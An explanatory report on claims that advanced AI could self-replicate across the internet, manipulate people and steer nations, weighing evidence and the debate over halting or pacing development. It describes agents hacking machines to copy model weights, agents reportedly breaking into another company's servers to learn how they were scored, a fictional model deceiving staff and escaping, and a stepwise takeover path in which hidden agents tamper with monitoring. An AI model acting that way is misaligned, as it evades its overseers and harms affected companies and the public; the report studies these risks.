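# Could advanced AI spread across the internet, steer nations and manipulate people at scale? The claims and the evidence

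## What the three claims say and how they can be tested

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, hold conversations and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Some researchers and company heads fear that more advanced systems could escape human control. People who want AI development halted often base their case on three claims about how this would happen: advanced AI could copy itself across the internet so that no one could shut it down, manipulate large numbers of people, and steer governments toward its own goals. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, as Veiga (2026) recalls in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate*. Warnings from inside the industry in September 2026 brought the worry back into the news.

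Researchers usually call such outcomes "loss of control". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, uses the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to report loss-of-control incidents, according to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). The definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), combines self-replication, deception and power-seeking in one sentence.

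A definition that broad suits a regulator but is hard to test. Copying a file to a stranger's computer and talking a voter out of an opinion are different tasks, so evidence that an AI can do one is little evidence that it can do the other. Even people who find the danger obvious struggle to describe it in detail. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic over safety, wrote that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" (quoted in ABC News, *A look at AI doomsday scenarios that researchers say could put humanity at risk*, 2026). Breaking each claim into the steps it needs avoids some of that difficulty, because researchers can test many of the steps separately.

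### Weights, compute and agents

A modern AI model is a large network of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a numerical strength called a weight, and training adjusts these weights using enormous amounts of data until the model's outputs improve. The result is a file of weights. For practical purposes that file is the model, because anyone who has it and suitable hardware can run it anywhere.

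Training or running a model takes expensive hardware. The processing power and memory required, called "compute", vary a great deal between models. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes running a model with about 27 billion weights on a single data-center chip. But the leading models "require massive data centers just to run them", according to John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, quoted in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026). Anyone arguing about whether AI could run on stolen computers therefore has to specify which model they mean.

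Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models on computers they control and let customers send requests over the internet. If something goes wrong, they can cut off access. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot recall it, and users can strip out its safeguards more easily. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the skill. If that gap holds, most of what closed models can do today will be available within about a year in models that no company can withdraw.

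A model on its own only produces output. An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. Software often called a harness carries out the model's instructions and feeds the results back to it. The claim about spreading depends on agents, since a chatbot that can only write text cannot move a file.

Agents have improved quickly. According to the safety report, at the end of 2025 they could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. That figure is now out of date. By July 2026, according to the Singapore paper, new models had raised the number of vulnerabilities that people were finding in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent. In September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that progress had been drastically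 faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors. The safety report's judgment that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control is based on evidence from before December 2025. The Singapore paper repeated that judgment in July, citing the report. The judgment needs to be checked again against the systems of late 2026.

### What each claim requires

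The spreading claim is that an AI system could put working copies of itself on machines its developer does not control and keep them running whatever anyone did. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of new technologies, described to Ortutay one way this could happen. In his scenario, a system finds a way to run on an outside cloud provider's hardware. Nobody shuts it down, because either it pays its own bill or the people paying do not know it is there. It then breaks into more machines or gets money to rent them.

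This path has four requirements. The system needs access to other machines, by renting them or breaking in. It needs to deliver a working copy, which means the weights, the software that runs them and the harness with its instructions. If any of these is missing, the copy does nothing. The receiving machine must have enough compute. The copies must also survive while people look for them. Ordinary malware already meets a version of these conditions. A worm is a program that spreads itself from machine to machine, and a botnet is a network of hijacked computers under common control. But a worm can be tiny, whereas a capable model is very large and needs special chips.

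The number of AI copies grows only if each one produces, on average, more than one successor before somebody removes it. Below that rate the outbreak dies out, however alarming its first days are. For the AI to be "beyond anyone's power to shut it down", it must not only grow but also survive removal efforts in which companies and governments cooperate and are willing to switch off machines they would rather keep.

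The manipulation claim is that advanced AI could manipulate people at scale. Persuasion is changing someone's beliefs or actions through communication, honest or not, and manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment. The two are easy to confuse in practice because most experiments measure whether people changed their minds, and fewer establish whether the method was fair. To manipulate a population, a system must influence individuals, reach enough of them, and produce changes that last until they matter.

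These quantities roughly multiply. To take invented numbers, suppose a conversation moves the average person by 10 points on a 100-point scale, one adult in twenty has such a conversation, and half the shift survives until election day. Average opinion across the population then moves by 10 × 0.05 × 0.5, or a quarter of a point. That could tip a very close vote but would go unnoticed in most others. The calculation leaves out rival campaigns pushing the other way, but it shows why a large effect in a laboratory does not establish power over a country, and why a small effect does not rule it out if it reaches enough people and lasts.

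The claim that AI could steer nations is the most ambitious of the three and the hardest to define. An AI system would have to influence a nation's decisions, whether through officials who rely on its advice, through voters, or through threats. It would also have to push toward goals of its own. A government that uses AI to mislead a rival's population doesn't meet this second requirement, because the government is doing the steering with AI as a new tool.

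"Goals of its own" can mean simply that a system pursues ends its developers or users did not intend, without implying that it has inner desires. This is usually called misalignment, and training alone can produce it. The safety report describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a simple game, where the coin was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent had learned to do something well, but it was not what the researchers intended. Bengio and colleagues write in the Singapore paper that scientists still largely lack an understanding of what coherent goals, if any, today's leading models have. A test therefore has to look at behavior, specifically whether a system keeps pushing toward the same outcome across many situations, including ones where its instructions call for something else.

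Governments could also lose control without any such push, if officials hand over one decision after another because the machine's advice is good and time is short. The safety report calls this passive loss of control and separates it from active loss of control, in which systems undermine oversight. The passive kind could be just as bad, but the steering claim, as campaigners usually state it, is about the active kind, so evidence that civil servants rely on chatbots does not support it.

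### How the claims fit together

In the usual scenario, the claims reinforce one another. If copies of an AI run on scattered machines, its developer can no longer stop it by switching off its own servers. An AI that can persuade people can also get their help with tasks it can't do alone. In tests that the safety report cites, for instance, models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent cloud computers. A person with a passport could pass them on a model's behalf. Influence over governments then removes the last safeguard, because governments could order data centers to shut down or cut network links.

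But each claim could be true without the other two. An AI worm might spread widely without persuading anyone. A chatbot might shift the views of millions without ever leaving its owner's data center, and its owner could still turn it off. A head of state might follow the advice of a misaligned system that has never copied itself and has no influence over the public.

A scenario that needs every link in the chain can be no more probable than its least likely link, so doubts about compute or goals count against the whole scenario. The links are correlated, though, because a general rise in capability would make several of them more likely at once. A single link can also cause serious harm by itself. In September, Amodei feared a persistent botnet taking over the entire internet and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which would require no influence over any government.

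### Capability and propensity

A capability is what a system can do when someone instructs it or gives it the chance, while a propensity is what it tends to do without being told. For example, if an assistant with access to a user's email deletes every message because the user asked it to, that demonstrates a capability. If it deletes every message when the user asked it only to tidy the inbox, that is evidence of a propensity, which is much more worrying.

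Self-replication means that an AI system places a working copy of a model on another computer and starts it. Most of the striking results on it concern what AI systems can do. Air and colleagues, most of whose work comes from the research group Palisade Research, told agents to break into a machine and install a working model there. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of the 36 runs in which it did not refuse, or 81 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and succeeded in 12 of the remaining 36. The refusals show that a model able to do this may still refuse when directly told to. These results don't show how often a model would try it unprompted.

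An AI system can have a propensity without having a motive. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Vishal Misra of Columbia University told Ortutay that the agents had communicated with one another "because they were rewarded for communicating". If Misra is right, training gave the agents a propensity to communicate, whether or not they had a motive.

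Bengio and colleagues argue in the safety report that loss of control would require an AI with the capability and propensity to cause harm, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. They judge the setting by how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. A customer-service chatbot and an agent that can create new cloud servers may run on the same model, but only the agent is in a position to spread.

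### Four grades of evidence

The evidence on these questions comes in four grades, and much of the public quarrel comes from treating one as another.

Some evidence comes from real events rather than experiments. As Veiga recounts, Anthropic reported in 2025 that hackers, very likely working for the Chinese state, had used its AI in a cyberattack on about 30 companies and government agencies. The attack shows that AI is useful to real attackers, but because people chose the targets, it is not evidence that AI would attack on its own initiative.

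Researchers have shown other things in controlled tests, such as the 81 percent result for Claude Opus 4.6. A controlled test lets researchers repeat the event and count the failures, but it is less realistic. In this one, each target machine had a single, easy weakness and no other defenses. The agent also copied the weights of an open model called Qwen, because it had no access to its own.

A third grade consists of extrapolations from measurements. According to the safety report, the length of task that agents can complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and anyone can extend that trend into the future. Amodei extrapolated more loosely, from the July break-in and the quickening pace of progress, when he warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. An extrapolation can fail because the trend changes, or because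 the thing measured, such as skill at programming tasks, is a poor predictor of the feared outcome.

The last grade is argument without a direct test. Veiga lists an AI system manipulating governments into conflict as one route to catastrophe. The case for it rests on reasoning about how future systems and frightened officials would behave. Readers can judge that reasoning by checking its premises, but some of it will stay untested because nobody can run a trial in which an AI system pushes two real states toward war.

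## The case for halting or slowing AI development

People who fear losing control of advanced AI disagree about the remedy. Some want governments to stop development of the most capable systems, either for a set time or until scientists know how to build them safely. Others want companies to keep building them, but more slowly and with outside monitoring. The two groups want different laws and expect different things of China, which is easy to miss because they describe similar scenarios of AI escaping human control.

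### From a six-month pause to a ban

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading laboratory agreed. In October 2025 the institute published the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, whose signers wanted governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Superintelligence usually means AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental work. Unlike the pause proposed in 2023, the prohibition would have no set length and might never end, because it would stay in place until both conditions were met.

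Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, gave the fullest argument for a halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that nobody writes a modern AI's behavior line by line, and engineers cannot tell from the trained weights what the finished system will pursue. Training on hard tasks favors systems that keep working toward an outcome and find ways around obstacles, because hard tasks require it, but the outcome may not be the one the engineers intended. They compare this with evolution. Natural selection favored human ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners with no energy in them.

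Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence, a system much smarter than any person, would have reason to push people aside if it had no concern for them. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, and people both hold resources and interfere. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know how such a system would win, just as a beginner who can predict losing to the best chess program cannot predict its moves.

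Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers normally learn from failures, but a safety method for superintelligence has to work on the first system that could defeat its makers, having been tested only on weaker ones. They conclude that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like present methods. They want an international treaty that puts large clusters of AI chips under supervision, with military force as the last resort against a country that refuses.

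The book also contains an escape story. A fictional company, Galvanic, runs its new model, Sable, overnight on 200,000 chips to see whether it can solve famous mathematical problems. With that much time to think, Sable works out that it could achieve more outside the company's control, and it hides this from the staff. After Galvanic releases the model to customers, copies of Sable steal its weights and start running on outside hardware. Sable obtains money, hires or deceives people to do physical work, and eventually releases an engineered disease. The survivors rely on AI to treat the sick and replace lost workers, which gives Sable more hardware and influence until it no longer needs people.

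All three claims appear in this story, in which Sable spreads, manipulates people and makes societies dependent on it. But Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story as an illustration, and their argument does not require any particular step in it. If stolen computers turned out to be too weak to run Sable, they would reply that a smarter system would find another way. Objections to a single route therefore don't defeat the argument, but no measurement of worms or chatbots could refute it either. The argument depends on two premises that researchers can only partly test today: that training leaves a system with unintended ends, and that a much smarter system would pursue them against human resistance.

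Anthony Aguirre's scenario, in which a system runs unnoticed on a cloud provider's hardware, is far more ordinary. It depends only on the claim that AI could spread across the internet, and researchers can test much of it by checking whether an agent can open an account, earn money, pass an identity check and avoid notice. It could begin with a system well short of superintelligence. It also offers a better chance of recovery, since a provider that discovers the system can switch it off.

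### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont announced that he would propose a permanent ban on superintelligence and an immediate pause on advanced AI. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Walker, 2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. Sanders cited the July attack on Hugging Face and argued that if company leaders admit they are losing control of a dangerous technology, society should not let them make it more advanced.

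Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the bill on September 23. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could be easily modified to do so. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

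Matching people across many tasks is a much lower threshold than most writers on superintelligence have in mind. OpenAI released a model called Astra on the day of Sanders's announcement, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly as able as people at most mental work. If Brockman was right, the ban might cover a product already on the market. The part of the definition about disempowerment comes closest to the claim that AI could steer nations. That part concerns only capability, so a regulator would not have to show that a system had any tendency to overthrow anyone.

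The ban on superintelligence has no end date. Work on other advanced AI would stop until a new cabinet-level department had written rules and set up a process for reviewing models. The department would monitor frontier systems, meaning the most capable ones, for dangerous capabilities and supervise the removal of those capabilities. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Sanders and Casar give two examples of dangerous capabilities, subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorized cyberattacks, both of which an AI would need to spread and stay running. The summary does not mention mass manipulation.

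A person who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare with those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The United States would also seek international agreements and use tools such as export controls to keep anyone else from building superintelligence.

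*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that nobody should play such games. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course. Neither statement depends on how AI would cause a disaster.

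Cappelletti reported that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules, and that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. Congress had not passed it by early December. If it doesn't pass before the session ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won November's midterm elections, as Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), so a new version might get more support, though Trump could veto it.

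### Laboratory staff ask for a brake

The campaign for a slowdown came from inside the industry. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces it and gives an early count of 1,224 signatures. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later. The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to one tally Mowshowitz quotes, they made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's AI employees. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also helped shape its language.

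The signers say that companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. If that happens, AI could advance too quickly for anyone to understand or control the results. Society may then need more time, but each company and country is under heavy pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone at once. The signers therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now.

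This pressure resembles the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose every company would rather see all of them slow down than all of them race. Each company still gains by racing, because it pulls ahead if the others slow down and avoids falling behind if they don't. So they all race, which leaves each of them worse off than if all had slowed down. A rule that binds every company would let them slow down together, provided that each can check that the others obey.

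The letter makes none of the three claims. It warns about the speed at which AI could improve, which would make any of them more likely to come true. The wording was loose enough for people with very different views to sign. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee, who posts under the name viemccoy, signed despite opposing a stop and promised to fight any permanent pause.

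Soares thought the signers had been too timid. In a response that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2 to 20 percent chance of destroying civilization or a chance above 90 percent, and that officials would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed about it in that way. He also objected to the phrase "emerging risks", which a casual reader might take to mean models that break out of test environments and hack companies. He suspected the signers meant something closer to his own scenario, in which AI systems learn to hide their tracks, copy themselves and make themselves smarter, then build factories that turn out robots and data centers until humans have nowhere left to live. That scenario depends on AI spreading and on new technology, and requires little persuasion.

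Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in the second week of September and, in a series of social media posts, accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives (Gibson, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, 2026). He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #81*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then gave a personal estimate of more than 10 percent for the risk of extinction within a decade, though he judged current models low-risk. Coxon's resignation mattered because he had worked at a company that presents itself as more careful than its rivals, but it is less useful as evidence for the three claims because he admitted that specific scenarios were hard to describe.

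### Amodei's forecast

Days later, on September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which reversed part of what he had argued in January. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, recalls that Amodei had already called AI an existential risk then, but had thought it basically impossible to slow down because autocracies would carry on while democracies held back. In the January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) also saw a decent chance that much stronger action would become necessary, but only after "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today".

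Two developments changed Amodei's mind. One was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build its own successors, which he feared could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control these systems. The other was the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents went after targets that nobody had assigned them. He thought it was a mistake to dismiss the attack as one company's failure, since similar but milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

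He forecasts that a swarm of agents as misaligned as the July group, but more capable, could take over the internet with a botnet within 6 to 12 months. Counted from the essay's date, that is March to September 2027.

Amodei's forecast is narrower than the headlines it produced. Of the three claims, it relies only on the one about AI spreading across the internet. He describes what a swarm could do if its behavior were as bad as in July, but he gives no probability and doesn't calculate how many computers a swarm could hijack or how long it would hold them. If companies fixed the behavior, he could be wrong about the danger even if he was right about the capability. The damage he fears at that stage is comparable to that of the costliest hurricanes and far short of extinction, though he expects it to grow with more powerful AI.

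Amodei proposes three measures, which he says companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside experts roughly the access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety promises and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for competitors.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
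- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones as far as possible, while taking seriously the problem of verifying that everyone complies.

Amodei rules out a halt. Pacing, as he uses the word, lets training and technical progress continue but gives companies enough time to make each model safe and outsiders enough time to confirm it. He wants the benefits of AI, which he thinks could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also thinks the 2023 proposal for a pause came too early to be useful. Models then could not act coherently in the world or seriously deceive anyone, so studying them would have revealed little about dangerous systems. Current models show many of the faults researchers need to understand, and he thinks an extra year or two spent studying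 them could greatly reduce the danger.

Other industry leaders responded warmly. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the company was considering a slowdown, Gibson reported. Pachocki had gone further a few days earlier, writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (quoted in *Pacing consensus*, Sloan, 2026).

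In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but denies that the industry should set its own pace. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public while Amodei, its chief executive, called for restraint. Amodei had cited bank supervisors who work alongside bank employees as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Karpf replies that banks accept those supervisors because the law requires it and the fines are heavy. He argues that if evaluators sit next to Anthropic's engineers for a fifth of the pay, many will apply for jobs there, and that if the company's own funders match the higher salaries, the evaluators will not be independent. A law that required evaluators and paid for them would answer much of his objection, which is to voluntary oversight.

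### Cotra's path from one company to the state

Ajeya Cotra helped investigate the Hugging Face attack with the research groups METR and Redwood Research. In late August she wrote on her Substack, as quoted in the technology newsletter Platformer, that the attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She was comparing the agents' behavior with what a takeover would require, not saying that a takeover was more than 50 percent likely.

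Her scenario starts inside an AI company and needs no escape onto the wider internet:

1. Agents set up a rogue deployment, meaning copies that run on the company's own computers without the staff's knowledge.
2. The hidden agents tamper with the security and monitoring systems that could expose them.
3. The company goes on training more capable models. The hidden agents draw these into the group and try to align them with the group's interests.
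4. The stronger models protect the hidden operation and extend it through more of the company's systems.
5. Staff hand over more and more work to AI, until the group effectively runs the company and controls the development of its successors.
6. Governments and armed forces may by then depend fully on these systems, which would put "hard power", the ability to use force, within the group's reach.

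Cotra attaches a date only to the beginning of this chain. She expected that agents would probably be *capable* of establishing a rogue deployment within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. She thought that another jump like the one she had seen in July, with more agents cooperating on longer and more ambitious plans and hiding them better, could motivate them to try very hard. She calls it plausible that a rogue deployment could spiral into a takeover, which is a much weaker judgment than her forecast about capability.

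Among those who want AI halted or slowed, Cotra gives the clearest account of how AI could come to steer a nation. In this account, officials depend on a product whose supplier has unknowingly lost control of it. Mass persuasion plays no part, and the AI agents have to deceive only the supplier's staff and monitoring tools.

A rogue deployment inside an AI company avoids an obstacle in Aguirre's and Amodei's scenarios, where a swarm on hijacked home computers has to find enough compute for a large model. Suitable chips are already on site, but the company owns them and can inspect or wipe them. The chain also requires the agents to pass their aims on to each new generation of models while engineers retrain those models for other purposes. The July agents' attack gives limited support for this, because it demonstrated large-scale cooperation and concealment but not an aim passed from one generation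 to the next. Cotra noted that the agents did not try very hard to deceive people or plan far ahead, because they were concentrating on the automated program that scored their work. She thought they could easily have done more.

### What became of Amodei's plan

On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that has organized earlier warnings about AI, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signers accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also pointed to the company's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (The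 Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week (*AISN #86*, its newsletter, 2026). The statement is better evidence of distrust in Anthropic than of support for a halt, because the signers are such a mixed group. Its complaint is about self-improvement and does not depend on any of the three claims.

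In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) reports some progress on each part of his plan. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The White House had advocated similar steps for the industry in a document called the Accord on Super Intelligence, and had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. None of these steps yet limits the speed of development.

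The sequel outlines a federal law that would require companies to assess the risks of new models, submit them to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, even if the company used it only internally. States could pass stricter rules in most areas, and a company that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

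The most novel proposal is a waiting period. A company that finished a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic promised to try a shorter version on its own, waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modeled how much time these measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, generously assumes that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model. He estimates that it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day version, kept up throughout, would delay them by about two weeks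 and four weeks respectively. Anthropic is also delaying a pretraining run, the first large stage of building a new model, by six weeks. Lifland estimates that this gains two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though he suspects that figure is slightly too low.

These are median results with wide uncertainty, but they fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei said in September he hoped for. Lifland estimates that Amodei's proposed rule would at first add less than half a year, and that the experiment Anthropic has promised would add about a month at most. An agency that used its power to extend the wait could make up some of the difference, but Congress would have to create that power.

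Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, reached a similar result by multiplication. If six more generations of Anthropic's models separate the present from the point of no return, 14 days for each generation comes to 84 days. In September he had compared Amodei to a driver going 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing to 50. After reading the sequel, he changed the second figure to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) and wrote that the driver needs to stop the car.

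### Where halters and slowers part

Much of the disagreement is about how long it would take to make powerful AI safe. Amodei believes that careful work can make the risks very small and that an extra year or two would help greatly. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown. Yudkowsky and Soares care less about the length of the delay than about what researchers would do with it, because they doubt that lessons from today's models will carry over to a system that can outwit its makers. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who supported the July letter, complains that Amodei asserts his optimism without defending it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that good safeguards solve most problems with current systems but does not accept that the same approach will be enough for superintelligence.

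The two camps also disagree about China. In his second essay Amodei calls a stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks the rivalry makes a deal with China necessary. The American lead is much shorter than the many years he thinks safety requires, so a slowdown in the United States alone cannot be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then negotiate. If China was determined to race anyway, he would resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead. Sanders is more hopeful about a deal and cites Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev.

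An international agreement strong enough to hold would carry its own risks. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay broadly sympathetic to restraint, warns that many international schemes would concentrate power and centralize AI development, and that a badly designed one could give authoritarian governments an advantage. Centralization also bears on the claim that AI could steer nations, because if one supervised project replaced many competing companies, a misaligned system inside it could gain influence over several governments at once.

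The camps also disagree about whether a company should stop by itself. Anthropic's research institute has argued that a lone pause would achieve much less than a collective one that outsiders could verify. According to a summary from Fudan University, the institute reasons that the company would fall behind technically and commercially while its competitors carried on. Häggström disagrees, arguing that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or prevent it, whatever others do. He supports a position called Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness, whose supporters expect a company's public decision to stop to draw attention to the danger. His principle applies only to someone who accepts that the company is on track to destroy the world. Amodei doesn't accept this, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

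## The case that the scenarios are speculative or aimed at the wrong danger

People who want to halt AI development and people who want to slow it agree that advanced AI might escape human control. Some critics think the scenarios leave out the hard steps between a capable model and a catastrophe. Others accept that the capabilities are real, or soon will be, but expect criminals, governments and company leaders to do the damage by using AI for their own purposes. Many critics believe both, but the two positions lead to different policies. If the scenarios skip steps, governments can wait for better evidence before doing anything drastic, whereas the danger from people calls for acting now against misuse rather than rogue AI.

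### Missing steps

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity company SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, dismisses the scenarios as "sci-fi". In ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), he says they appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking" and that the leading laboratories are drawn to them because they help with recruiting. Coxon had difficulty describing specific scenarios, which gives the objection some support.

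In *Some of All Fears*, the commentator Andrew Sharp (2026) lists some of the obstacles that the scenarios ignore. Nuclear launch procedures require several people to act, and refining nuclear material is extremely difficult. Most large companies and financial institutions keep "air-gapped" backups, copies on machines with no network connection, so an attacker who wiped the live records could not reach them. Sharp calls the industry's fears "vague and unfalsifiable" and complains that they assume people will be powerless to respond.

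RAND, an American research organization, reached a similar conclusion about nuclear weapons in 2025. According to ABC News, its researchers found that AI could not currently cause nuclear weapons to be used, because command systems have strict safeguards. They added that this could change if armed forces included AI in the chain of decisions or if an AI system gained unauthorized access.

The charge that these fears are unfalsifiable fits Yudkowsky and Soares, whose argument does not depend on any one route to disaster. Amodei at least gave dates for his forecast of a botnet, but a 2027 without one would not refute it, because the forecast concerns only what a swarm *could* do.

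Sharp also cites the industry's past alarms. In 2019 Amodei and other OpenAI researchers thought GPT-2, an early text generator, was too dangerous to release. OpenAI released the full model later that year without disaster. False alarms are a good reason to trust a forecaster less, but they are weak evidence about newer systems that have already broken into another company's servers.

Sharp concedes that he can imagine a distant future in which agents escape, roam the internet on rented hardware and scam people for the money to pay for it, which is close to Aguirre's scenario. His case depends less on whether AI can copy itself than on his doubt that such agents will have malicious aims of their own, or that people will be unable to do anything about them.

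The mathematician Cathy O'Neil objects to a different step. In *AI Threatens the Internet, Not Humanity*, O'Neil (2026) says the usual story begins with people handing their finances, power grids or weapons to agents that work obediently and smoothly until they turn. She replies that real agents make mistakes all the time and have already schemed and hacked, so anyone who has watched them has good reason not to hand over a power grid. She rejects the extinction story but still thinks the companies have built a tool that can take down the internet, and modern life with it, which is close to Amodei's nearer-term fear.

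### Trained behavior or rogue behavior?

Critics also accuse the industry of anthropomorphism, or reading human motives into software. An agent that breaks out of a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software, may only be producing the sort of steps that scored well in training, rather than seeking freedom as an escaping prisoner would.

Misra, who had said that OpenAI's agents communicated because training rewarded it, explains the whole July attack the same way. He told Ortutay that the agents did exactly what they had learned to do, and that the sandboxes were so lax that no security engineer would have let the system run. Guerrero-Saade calls the episode negligence. In Hall (2026), *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits, says much the same about the incidents in general.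 He thinks better security may be the more attainable place to start, though he admits that alignment looks much harder than his own work.

If Misra is right, the July attack is weak evidence that AI systems have lasting aims. The agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Once they had that information, they had no obvious further use for outside access, whereas Cotra's path to a takeover requires much more than such a short-lived goal.

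But Misra's account doesn't show that the behavior is safe. Nobody at OpenAI asked the agents to attack another company. An agent that has learned to get a high score by any available means is misaligned in the ordinary sense, like the agent in the coin game.

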